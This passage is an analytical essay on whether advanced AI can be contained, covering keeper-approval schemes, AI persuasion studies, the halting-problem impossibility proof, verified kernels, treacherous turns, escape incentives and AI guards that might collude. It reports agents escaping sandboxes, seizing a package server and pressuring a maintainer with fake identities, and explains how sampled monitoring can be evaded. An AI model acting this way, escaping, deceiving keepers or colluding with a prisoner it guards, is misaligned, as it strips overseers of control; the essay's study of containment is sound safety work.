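Using several keepers helps only if they have to agree. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of persuading any one of three keepers, and each decides independently. If all three must approve a release, the chance of release is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. If any one of them can release the system alone, it is

1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.27,

or 27%, nearly three times the risk with a single keeper. As with layers of a sandbox, independence is optimistic, because people with similar training are likely to find the same arguments convincing.

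Joint approval takes staff time and delays legitimate changes. Keepers who face many routine requests may also start approving whatever a colleague has already signed, which would make three signatures little safer than one. Developers can limit the delay by requiring several people to approve any loosening of the confinement but allowing any one of them to stop the system.

Another precaution is to separate the people who talk to the system from the people who can release it. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum discussion started by Byzantine Laser, one participant compared the games with real prisons. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but few get out that way, because the decision belongs to an institution with rules and sanctions. Byzantine Laser proposed giving control of the AI's computers and outside connections to people who have little or no contact with it. Another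 participant pointed out that psychologists talk to prisoners without holding the keys to their cells.

The weakness of this separation is that the people who can release the system need some basis for their decisions. If they rely on a colleague who has spent weeks talking to the system, it can still influence them indirectly. They could gather their own evidence, but that would duplicate much of the colleague's work. Separation also does not address advice that people can follow without changing the confinement, such as advice to run a program the system wrote or build something it designed.

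### Measuring how well AI persuades

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion in controlled experiments, mostly on political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

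The finding that conversations were roughly 40–50% more persuasive than a fixed message supports allowing a contained system to write reports but not to chat. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. Requiring a system to write in a dry, factual style may therefore protect its readers less than expected, unless somebody checks the facts.

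Persuasive effects were smaller where people already had firm commitments. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* that a model arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

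*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who could earn money by persuading. Participants took a quiz with cash rewards for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. They went along with the model about 68% of the time and with the human persuaders about 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind the systems of 2026, so the AI-box games, in which a human plays the AI, probably no longer overstate how persuasive a real system would be.

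### Changing an opinion and breaking a rule

A participant who moves a slider from 30 to 46 loses nothing and is accountable to no one, whereas a keeper who releases a system breaks an explicit rule, may lose a job over it, and has usually decided in advance to refuse. A shift in opinion also may not lead to action. If keepers released a system only when their support for doing so passed 90 on the same scale, moving one of them from 5 to 21 would not affect containment.

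The average shift can also understate the danger. If a developer has 100 keepers who can each release the system alone, it has to worry about the most susceptible one, and an average over thousands of people reveals little about that person. A system might also succeed without changing anyone's opinion of the rule, by convincing a keeper that the rule doesn't cover the case at hand or that someone senior has already approved an exception.

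Experiments on deception come closer to this. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 101 people were sent emails designed to get them to click a link. When AI had researched the recipient and written the message, 54% clicked, the same rate as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary junk email. But people can click a link in a moment of inattention, whereas a well-designed release procedure would take longer and involve other people. In July 2026, AISI's agents attempted something more demanding when they used invented identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

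Older research on hospital nurses, in which humans did the persuading, suggests that compliance depends heavily on the surrounding procedure. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug, against hospital rules. All but one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew and let them consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply.

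## Is there a proof that containment is impossible?

The 2026 incidents show that containment can fail, but they don't show that it is impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument that it is. The paper proves that no program can correctly predict, in every possible case, whether another program will harm people. The proof is valid, but it only covers prediction, which many containment measures don't require.

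### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that prints a word and stops, while others run forever, such as one that counts upwards without limit. It can be hard to tell which a program will do. Suppose a program checks every even number from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Predicting whether it will stop means settling Goldbach's conjecture, a problem that dates from 1742. Running the program doesn't help unless it stops, because a program that is still running might stop later.

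The halting problem is to find a single method that always determines correctly whether any given program will finish on any given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such method exists. If one did, a programmer could write a contrary program that reads another program's code and uses the method to predict whether that program would finish if given its own code as input. The contrary program then runs forever if the prediction is "finishes" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own code, it does the opposite of what the method predicts it will do, so the method is wrong in at least one case.

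People can still settle individual cases. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When their paper came out in 2021, there were about 40 machines with five internal states that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. But the difficulty grows quickly with the number of states. The record six-state machine in their paper takes more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps to stop.

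### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE if not. Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run otherwise. The "harming problem" is to build a version of Harm that always finishes with the right answer. The "containment problem" is to build both functions.

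The proof that Harm cannot exist has five steps:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and is correct for every program and input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
3. T harms nobody, because it is cut off. So HaltHarm does harm if T finishes, and does none if T runs forever.
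4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm, without running HaltHarm itself. TRUE means that T finishes on I, and FALSE means that it never does.
5. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

Control can't exist either, because it relies on Harm. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. To do so, they assume that it could run any program and that at least one action available to it harms people.

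Every checker will therefore give a wrong answer, or never give one, for some programs. The theorem does not show how common those programs are, or whether they include any AI system that people want to build.

The proof also doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. A web browser can run whatever program a website sends it, so the same reasoning applies to browsers and any other general-purpose software. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, noting that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but concede that computability theory can't settle that question.

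*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to a 1953 proof by Henry Gordon Rice. Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about what a program does for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

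### What the theorem leaves open

A perfect checker would always give an answer, never approve a harmful program, and never refuse a safe one. The theorem shows that no checker can do all three, but a developer can choose which one to give up.

| Checker's rule | Always answers | Never approves a harmful program | Never refuses a safe program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anything not proved safe within an hour | Yes | Yes | No |
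| Approve anything not proved harmful within an hour | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wait for a proof either way | No | Yes | Yes |

The first rule is the natural one for containment. It would refuse HaltHarm in all the difficult cases, but losing that program would not matter. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend designing for this kind of check from the start. They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI model, but argue that developers can build provably aligned systems from operations already proved aligned. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

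The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory, which real computers don't have. A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states. If it runs for more than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps with no outside input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. So the halting problem can be solved in principle for a real computer. In practice the solution is useless, since 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

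Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a similar distinction in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. An algorithm can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though it may need an infeasible amount of computing. But no algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems at once. The paper argues that an AGI needs the broader guarantee because it may rewrite itself into a different system.

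A time limit is more practical. If HaltHarm may run for only an hour, a developer can run T alone for an hour to find out whether HaltHarm would reach the harmful step. This is harder with an agent that reads email or websites, because the developer doesn't know in advance what it will read.

The proof's most important limit is that a sandbox can prevent harm without predicting what a program will do. It could run HaltHarm safely as long as the harmful action needs something that the sandbox doesn't provide. In the programming test described earlier, the agent's machine can contact only the package server, whatever the agent tries to do. The sandbox also blocks harmless requests, such as one to read a manual on a public website. It therefore doesn't "contain" the agent as Alfonseca and colleagues define the term, because their definition requires letting every harmless program run. Developers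 already accept this loss of usefulness.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a monitor that checks each action as the agent attempts it, at least for actions that are easy to recognise. For example, the monitor has to identify a request to a forbidden address when it arrives, which is much easier than working out beforehand whether the agent will ever make one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) applies reasoning like that of Alfonseca and colleagues to gatekeeping AI agents, but its title describes a limit on certifying programs, not on blocking their actions.

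CSER also replies that developers could build an advanced AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This was more persuasive in 2021 than it is now, because today's agents routinely write and run their own code, and much of their value comes from it. For these agents, limits on what the code can affect are a better answer to the theorem than limits on which programs they run.

### Would a cautious checker approve anything useful?

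The best reply from defenders of the impossibility argument is that a checker that refuses whatever it can't prove safe may refuse every system worth having. A strict checker would refuse every large language model today, because nobody has proved that any of them is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues add that formal verification, mathematically proving that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. People want a superintelligence to help with problems like epidemics and climate change, which don't fit such restrictions.

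Hasan (2026) proves in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that a fixed verifier that never approves a bad system can't certify every good one once their Kolmogorov complexity is high enough. More computing power doesn't remove this limit. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce a given piece of data, so it is high for data with no simple description.

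But Hasan's result, like the original theorem, doesn't show whether a verifier would miss the systems developers want. Hasan recommends that each system come with its own proof of compliance, which would make little sense if useful systems could never have one. The current lack of proofs for language models is a stronger reason for pessimism than either theorem, though better methods could provide them.

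Defenders can also point out that "harm" is hard to define formally. A developer can state exactly what it means for a program to send data to only one address, but nobody can do the same for harming no one, because that depends on how people react, how far ahead to look and what counts as harm. A checker therefore has to use a substitute definition, which a program can satisfy while still doing damage. This is a serious problem for proving an AI system safe, but it is separate from the theorem, which assumes a perfect definition and shows that prediction would fail even then.

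Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions. They say the best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Every other safety measure also has a positive error rate, so this conclusion is much milder than their title suggests. However, a checker that is wrong about only one in a billion randomly picked programs might still be easy to fool if a capable system can search for those programs.

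### Yampolskiy's case for uncontainability

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, uses the theorem as part of a broader argument that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy reproduces the proof under the heading "Uncontainability", but notes that it succeeds "only for arbitrary programs". The other support in that passage is expert opinion. For example, Yampolskiy cites Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), who reviewed containment research in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* and worried that designers were building safeguards without connecting them, which "may lead to AGI leakage". This concern is a reason to coordinate safeguards better, but it doesn't show that containment is impossible.

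Yampolskiy also considers the main objection to using Rice's theorem in this way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell argues that people build the machine themselves, rather than receiving it from outer space, so they can build one whose behaviour they can check. Yampolskiy agrees in theory but expects this approach to fail in practice, because few AI researchers work on safety. A leading machine-learning conference drew more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there might draw 100. Yampolskiy infers that safety-minded researchers have about a 1% chance of building the first AGI, or about 9% if they are ten times as productive as their colleagues. Even then, there would be a 91% chance of facing an "arbitrary" AI.

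The calculation is weak because workshop attendance is a poor measure of who will build what kind of AI, and the companies closest to AGI employ safety researchers as well as other staff. The argument also uses "arbitrary" to mean both "any possible" and "carelessly built". The theorem is about a method that must work for every possible program, but a carelessly built AI is one particular program, which people can study, test and put in a sandbox.

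Yampolskiy has a better point about how developers make these systems. Russell's reply excludes methods that guarantee nobody will understand the result, and modern training comes close to that. Developers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line, and they can't yet work out most of it by inspecting the finished model. This makes proofs about the model very hard to obtain. Proofs about the sandbox don't face the same difficulty, because people write its code line by line.

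The disagreement is partly about how safe AI must be. Yampolskiy holds that the best available outcome is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe, and that this isn't good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Someone who demands certainty will find the theorem decisive, but it doesn't show how often real containers fail, which someone who wants the risk to be low will need to know.

### The 2021 headlines

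The theorem attracted little academic controversy, but the press made it sound like proof that AI in general can't be controlled. The Max Planck Society, which employed two of the researchers, issued a press release titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which said it would be "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI. Further down, the release described the result more accurately, saying that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm.

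News sites mostly followed the first version. Technology Decisions' *Can we control super-intelligent AI?* (2021) answered "Scientists think not", and ScienceAlert answered the same question with "Almost definitely not". TNW's *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) was closer because it mentioned algorithms. The headline of Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021) also answered no, yet Alfonseca told the same reporter, "It can be controlled in some cases, but not all."

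Several of these articles quoted Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, who said that a containment algorithm might stop working without anyone knowing whether it was still analysing the threat. He concluded that this would make the algorithm unusable. But an operator could set a deadline and refuse any program not approved by then.

The researchers' wording contributed to the confusion. The abstract of the 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* mentioned the major proposals for containment, then called "such containment" impossible. By 2021 they had changed this to "total containment", which is more accurate, but they kept the title. In Motherboard's *Containing a Superintelligent AI Is Theoretically Impossible* (2016), Alfonseca also went further than the theorem, expressing the belief that nobody could feasibly ensure that a superintelligent AI would never harm people. That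 opinion about feasibility may be true, but the proof doesn't establish it.

### Proving the container correct

Researchers have also produced proofs that support containment. CSER mentions that formal verification has guaranteed that an operating system was implemented correctly. The best-known example is seL4, a very small kernel that mainly keeps programs apart and controls what each can access. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the first proof of its correctness in 2009. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years, including the work on tools.

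Klein's team proved that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification describes. This rules out classes of flaw that attackers commonly exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs extended the guarantee to the compiled machine code on some processors. The later proofs also showed that a program can't read or change data without permission. These guarantees hold for any program running on the kernel, however clever or hostile, so nobody has to predict what the program will do. Yampolskiy quotes Klein as saying that nobody can verify the safety of a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected. But Klein's work on the kernel suggests that people could verify the container instead.

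The guarantees depend on assumptions:

- **Hardware.** The processor and memory must behave as the proof describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let programs on many common processors infer secret data from tiny differences in timing. The seL4 proofs do not cover timing channels like these, which are a modern form of Lampson's covert channels.
- **Unverified code.** The 2009 proof took for granted the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level code. It also covered only a single processor core.
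- **Devices.** Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory directly. The proof assumes that something prevents them from overwriting the kernel.
- **Configuration.** The kernel enforces whatever permissions it receives. If an operator gives a program access to the network by mistake, the kernel will correctly provide it.

The last assumption matters most for the 2026 incidents. A verified kernel would still have passed the traffic along at Anthropic, where the internet connection was a mistake, and at AISI, where it was deliberate. It would have helped more at OpenAI, where one step of the escape relied on a kernel flaw. But a kernel proof doesn't cover the package server, which was an ordinary program with its own flaws, or the shared login that the agents used to leave messages.

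*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) discusses the July sandbox directly. In logic, the claim that a program never does harm is Π₁, which means that it covers an unlimited number of cases, so testing can refute it but never confirm it. The claim that a proof exists is Σ₁ and needs only one example, so a search may confirm it. Turing's result therefore doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular sandbox is safe. The paper adds that such a proof protects the deployed system only under four conditions, including that the proof-checking program accepts only genuine proofs and that the mathematical theory behind it is consistent.

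The other obstacle is labor. At the rate of the 2009 project, verifying a package server of a few hundred thousand lines would take hundreds of person-years, and the developers would have to redo part of the proof whenever they changed the code. AI systems that are good at mathematics may greatly reduce this work. For now, a developer who wants proofs has a strong reason to keep the trusted part of a sandbox small and to remove shared services that nobody could realistically verify.

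## Could containment hold a system more capable than its keepers?

The computability theorem applies equally to simple and highly capable programs, so it doesn't explain why greater ability should make containment harder. A separate, strategic argument is that a system much more capable than its keepers will find ways out that they never considered and so never blocked. Unlike the theorem, this claim can be true to a greater or lesser degree, and evidence can count for or against it.

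### Options nobody considered

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats boxing as a temporary, auxiliary measure. One example in the book shows how even a simple search can get past a restriction. Researchers set a program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor such circuits normally need. The program produced a circuit that worked, although the researchers at first thought it shouldn't. The circuit used the tracks on its board as an aerial and picked up signals from nearby computers. The program found this design by trying many circuits and keeping the ones that scored well, without any knowledge of radio or intent to evade the restriction.

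A superintelligence could search far more widely for a way out, and understand what it was doing. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and acts against its developers once it is strong enough to succeed. A system that wants to get out has as much reason to behave well in the box as one that doesn't, so its keepers learn little from its good behaviour. They may not see a failed escape attempt they could learn from, either.

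Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), take a harder line in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*). The publisher writes that in a conflict with such a system, "The contest wouldn't even be close" (description reproduced by Schweitzer Online). The book makes two claims, that the system's aims would conflict with ours and that we would lose, and containment matters mainly to the second.

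*The Problem*, MIRI's online introduction to the subject (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), adds that AI progress doesn't stop at human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If the skills needed for escape developed as quickly, a container that was adequate one year could be useless the next. Go is a favourable case for AI because a program can play millions of practice games, each with a clear result. Hacking has some of the same advantages, because a program can often check immediately whether an attack worked.

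*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the first year after the book's publication. It gives prominence to the breakout at OpenAI and stresses how the agents organised themselves by debating, pressuring one another and choosing leaders.

These events support part of the argument. The models were well short of superintelligence, yet they got out of a sandbox that OpenAI had "intended to isolate them from the internet", according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. But the models and their keepers were fairly evenly matched. OpenAI staff saw warnings and let the tests continue, which is a different problem from a plan that nobody could have recognised.

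### Why Carlsmith would restrict options anyway

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith (2025) names "superhuman strategies" as the central difficulty. These are plans that people couldn't have thought of beforehand, couldn't recognise as harmful while they were under way, or both. Keepers can't block a plan they can't imagine, but they may still catch it in progress. For instance, nobody foresaw the oscillator's improvised radio, but the researchers worked it out once they examined the circuit.

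Keepers can be at a disadvantage even against a system of equal skill. Carlsmith describes two equally good robbers, one who has to steal a painting and one who guards it. The guard could have devised any particular theft, but there may be too many possible thefts to block them all.

Containing a more capable system is even harder because checking its actions is expensive and slow. If overseers can check only one action in a thousand, chosen at random, and the system needs five harmful actions to escape, the chance that they miss all five is 0.999<sup>5</sup>, or about 99.5%. A system that needs 1,000 harmful actions would probably have at least one of them checked, but if it takes them all in a short burst, it may escape before anyone responds.

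According to Carlsmith, people working on alignment have been sceptical of boxing mainly because of superhuman strategies, a view summed up by Bostrom's line "sooner or later, it will out". Carlsmith thinks this pessimism has led them to neglect restrictions on AI systems' options, especially for systems near human level. Such systems have fewer superhuman strategies, and developers could use these systems to improve safeguards before building stronger ones.

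Imperfect containment can also help by making an escape attempt less attractive than cooperation. Suppose a system values a successful escape at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 30. An attempt with probability *p* of success is worth 100*p* to it, so it will try only if *p* is above 30%. A container that cuts *p* from 50% to 20% would therefore deter the system, even though an attempt would still succeed one time in five.

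Developers could also make cooperation more attractive. Carlsmith suggests offering the system resources, or keeping a copy and rewarding it later, once people can better tell what it wants and whether it cooperated. In the example, raising the value of cooperation from 30 to 60 would deter any attempt with less than a 60% chance of success. But a system with a 99% chance would still try unless cooperation was worth at least 99, which is why Carlsmith expects rewards to work best with weaker systems. Rewards also depend on what the system wants, so they give up one of containment's main attractions, which is that it works regardless of the system's goals.

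Carlsmith largely agrees with the pessimists about full superintelligence. Securing an environment against it would take superhuman work, and Carlsmith would view any safety plan that depends on this with "a lot of skepticism". By then, developers would also need a mature science of controlling AI systems' motives.

### Limits on any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, are more hopeful. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, they hypothesise that reliable safeguards are feasible, while accepting that perfect containment may never exist. They reason that a superintelligence would still face limits on what anyone can compute, learn from limited information or do to physical objects. Engineers could build safeguards on those limits, provided they state exactly what abilities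 the attacker has.

In one example, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored encryption keys to discovering new physics, Alice and Bob add protections. They keep their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leaks and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which combines each letter of the message with a random letter from a secret key that is as long as the message and used only once.

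If an AI intercepts "QXJ", a message encrypted with a one-time pad, one possible key turns it into "YES", another into "RUN", and others into every other three-letter sequence. All the keys are equally likely, so the intercepted text reveals only the message's length, however intelligent the AI is. Most other encryption relies on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly, and a cleverer attacker might discover how.

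However, the pad protects the message only on its way from Alice to Bob. AIvan could steal the key, or read the message on Alice's computer before she encrypts it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also consider that AIvan might persuade people to help it get round the protections, but they argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that developers can require several people to approve anything sensitive.

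*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists further limits on a superintelligence, including the speed of light, the energy needed for computation, imprecise measurement and the time physical processes take. These limits are real, but an agent could escape without coming near any of them, for example by exploiting a flaw in a package server. The RAND approach works best where the only way past a safeguard is to break a law of mathematics or physics, as with an intercepted message encrypted with a one-time pad. Most of a modern sandbox is ordinary software, which has no such guarantee.

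The RAND hypothesis also depends on people responding. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want safeguards to make attacks take more time and effort and be easier to detect, but delay helps only if somebody notices and acts. They would have to act before the system spreads. In another RAND paper, from November 2025, Vermeer found that existing technical tools were unlikely to be reliable against an AI that had already spread worldwide. Releasing a specialised AI to hunt it down remained speculative and might create new dangers.

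### Required approvals in Luuk's model

Luuk (2026), a researcher at Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that intelligence has little effect without relevant knowledge, and that neither has much effect without control, meaning the set of actions a system can take. Luuk concludes that developers should concentrate on limiting what a system can do and find out.

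Luuk simulated agents that make progress by testing ideas. Each agent has an intelligence score β between 0 and 1, which is the chance that it picks the best available idea instead of a random one. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

β + (1 − β)*r*.

When a tenth of the ideas are productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time. The more intelligent agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive ideas become rarer, but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two β values.

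Luuk then made some steps wait for authorisation. In a purely digital setting, this cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. An equal delay shrinks the faster agent's relative advantage. If one agent needs 100 days for a project and another needs 10, adding 50 days of approvals to both reduces the advantage from 10 times to 2.5 times.

The model supports using required approvals to slow systems down, but it assumes much of what the pessimists dispute. In the model, intelligence affects only which idea an agent tests next, so the agent can't find a faster test, forge an approval or discover an action that needs none. Luuk accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system with enough knowledge and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure. A software sandbox is also a purely digital setting, where Luuk concedes that these bottlenecks are weaker because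 trial and error is fast.

### Turchin's limited number of uses

In *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021), the aim is to use a powerful system only a few times. Turchin modelled containment on the defences of a nuclear power plant, which keeps a chain reaction at a steady level and shuts it down if it begins to grow. The equivalent danger is an AI that improves itself without limit. Turchin collected more than 50 measures and arranged them in four levels:

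1. Design the AI to fail safely.
2. Limit its abilities, watch for a treacherous turn and stop it from improving itself.
3. Isolate it from the outside world.
4. Prepare ways to stop it if it gets out.

A system can't hide an intention to deceive before it has formed one, so its first thought of deceiving its keepers may appear openly. Turchin allowed that the keepers might have only a millisecond to catch this treacherous turn, and recommended designs that lengthen that period and keep the system's thoughts readable.

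Turchin expected containment to fail eventually, so the model counts each use of the full system, which Turchin calls an "AI-tick". If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is

(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. It falls to 37% after 10,000 uses, and to practically zero after a million. People should therefore save the full system for problems that need it and hand the rest to narrower programs. For example, they could ask it once for a program that searches for life-extending drugs, then run that program as often as they liked. They would still have to make sure that the program was safe, which could be hard if a superintelligence wrote it.

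The more capable a system is, the fewer times it can acceptably be used. Turchin judged that a system with the equivalent of an IQ of 100 could run a billion times without threatening the world, though it might still make serious local mistakes. One with an IQ of 1,000 would be too dangerous to run even once. Turchin admitted that IQ is a poor measure of AI, and nobody knows where the threshold between the two lies.

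This plan suits a system that answers a few very important questions, but developers run agents in much larger numbers. In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of them on a single set of tests. A developer that limited itself to 1,000 uses would give up most of an agent's commercial value.

### Chess with missing pieces

Pessimists often compare containment to chess, where a beginner can't predict how a champion will win but can be confident that the champion will. Critics of the analogy usually reply that this confidence is justified only when the players start with equal pieces.

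Chess ratings make the point measurable. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

points per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses ratings to argue that "Superintelligence is not omnipotence." It puts the chess program AlphaZero at about 3,500 and a grandmaster at about 2,500. By its estimate, playing without a queen would reduce AlphaZero's effective strength to about 1,500, so the grandmaster should win easily.

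titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested the idea as an amateur rated about 1,100, who would have perhaps a one in a million chance against the program Stockfish in a normal game. When Stockfish started without a rook, titotal won about 2% of games. When it started without its two bishops, titotal won about half.

But Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent. As a commenter on the forum copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* pointed out, it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so it passes over attacks that would work against a person. Leela, another program, has versions trained to play with missing pieces. These choose moves suited to good but imperfect opponents, and they do much better.

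Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a test against strong human players who had prize money at stake and plenty of time. In 31 games without one of its rooks, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Every human who won played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another program. The report estimates that it now takes an international master, rated about 2,400, to play Leela evenly at this handicap. If Leela gives up only a knight, it takes a strong grandmaster.

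Leela's results also show that earlier estimates overstated how much handicaps help the human player. When Leela starts a fast game without its queen, a person now needs to be close to international master strength to break even, whereas the AlphaZero estimate implied that a rating of about 1,500 would be enough. Some of the difference arises because fast games favour the computer. At rook odds, Leela performed nearly 600 rating points better in fast games than in slow ones.

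These results partly support both sides. A weaker player with a large enough handicap can beat a superhuman one, and extra time helps people a good deal. But a handicap helps less as the stronger player improves, especially when that player trains with it. AI developers train agents inside sandboxes, so an agent may get a lot of practice working within the restrictions meant to contain it.

### The handicap in containment

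*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares the chess engine Leela's missing pieces to the handicaps that developers can impose on an AI. In containment, these include having no network connection, little time and no memory of earlier runs. The keepers also own the hardware. They can freeze the system, rerun it from the same starting point and test a barrier many times before the system first encounters it. They can also choose not to run the system at all.

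The developer therefore sets the handicap, which has to be much larger than one that produces a fair match, because a container that its occupant escapes half the time is useless. To hold the system's expected score to one in 1,000, the keepers would need an Elo lead of about 1,200 points after the handicap. If the system then improved by 200 points and the handicap stayed the same, its expected score would rise to about one in 317.

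Making the system useful reduces the handicap. In the programming test described earlier, connecting the agent to a package server removes part of its handicap, and giving it a colleague's files or an email account removes more. Customers and competition encourage developers to keep adding such access. As the agent improves, its handicap should grow to keep the risk the same, but connecting the agent also becomes more valuable. The handicap is therefore likely to shrink unless the developer or somebody outside the company sets a firm rule against reducing it.

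Containment also differs from chess because its rules aren't fully known, so an agent can discover an unknown flaw in its sandbox. It may also gain capabilities that the sandbox was meant to withhold, as OpenAI's agents did when they took control of the package server.

In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) objects to the analogy with chess, where the smarter player reliably finds a way to win. Kaveh argues that the physical world has more friction, because moving the materials for a machine civilisation around the globe takes a long time and people would notice the preparations. This is a good reason to doubt that an escape would quickly lead to human extinction. It is a weaker reason to doubt the escape itself, which may need only software and a network connection.

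### AI systems as guards

Another AI system might recognise a superhuman plan that people can't. A developer could have capable systems search a sandbox for flaws before anyone uses it, then monitor the system running inside it. Carlsmith, following Greenblatt and colleagues, divides guards into trusted and untrusted. A trusted guard is one that developers can assume isn't secretly working against them, such as a person or a fairly weak model. A second copy of the contained system would be untrusted.

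Trusted guards may be too weak to understand what they see, while untrusted ones might help the system they are guarding by approving its harmful actions or deliberately leaving a flaw in the sandbox. If the guards also have to be superintelligent, the developer has several dangerous systems to contain.

Cooperation between guard and prisoner isn't inevitable, since their aims may differ. The developer can also prevent them from communicating and mix fake escape attempts into the guard's normal work to see whether it reports them. Carlsmith notes that a dishonest guard is in a harder position than a dishonest prisoner. The prisoner can behave perfectly thousands of times and attack once, at a rare moment it chooses. A guard that behaves well almost all the time will report almost every real attack, so to help the prisoner it has to let real attacks through while still reporting the fake ones.

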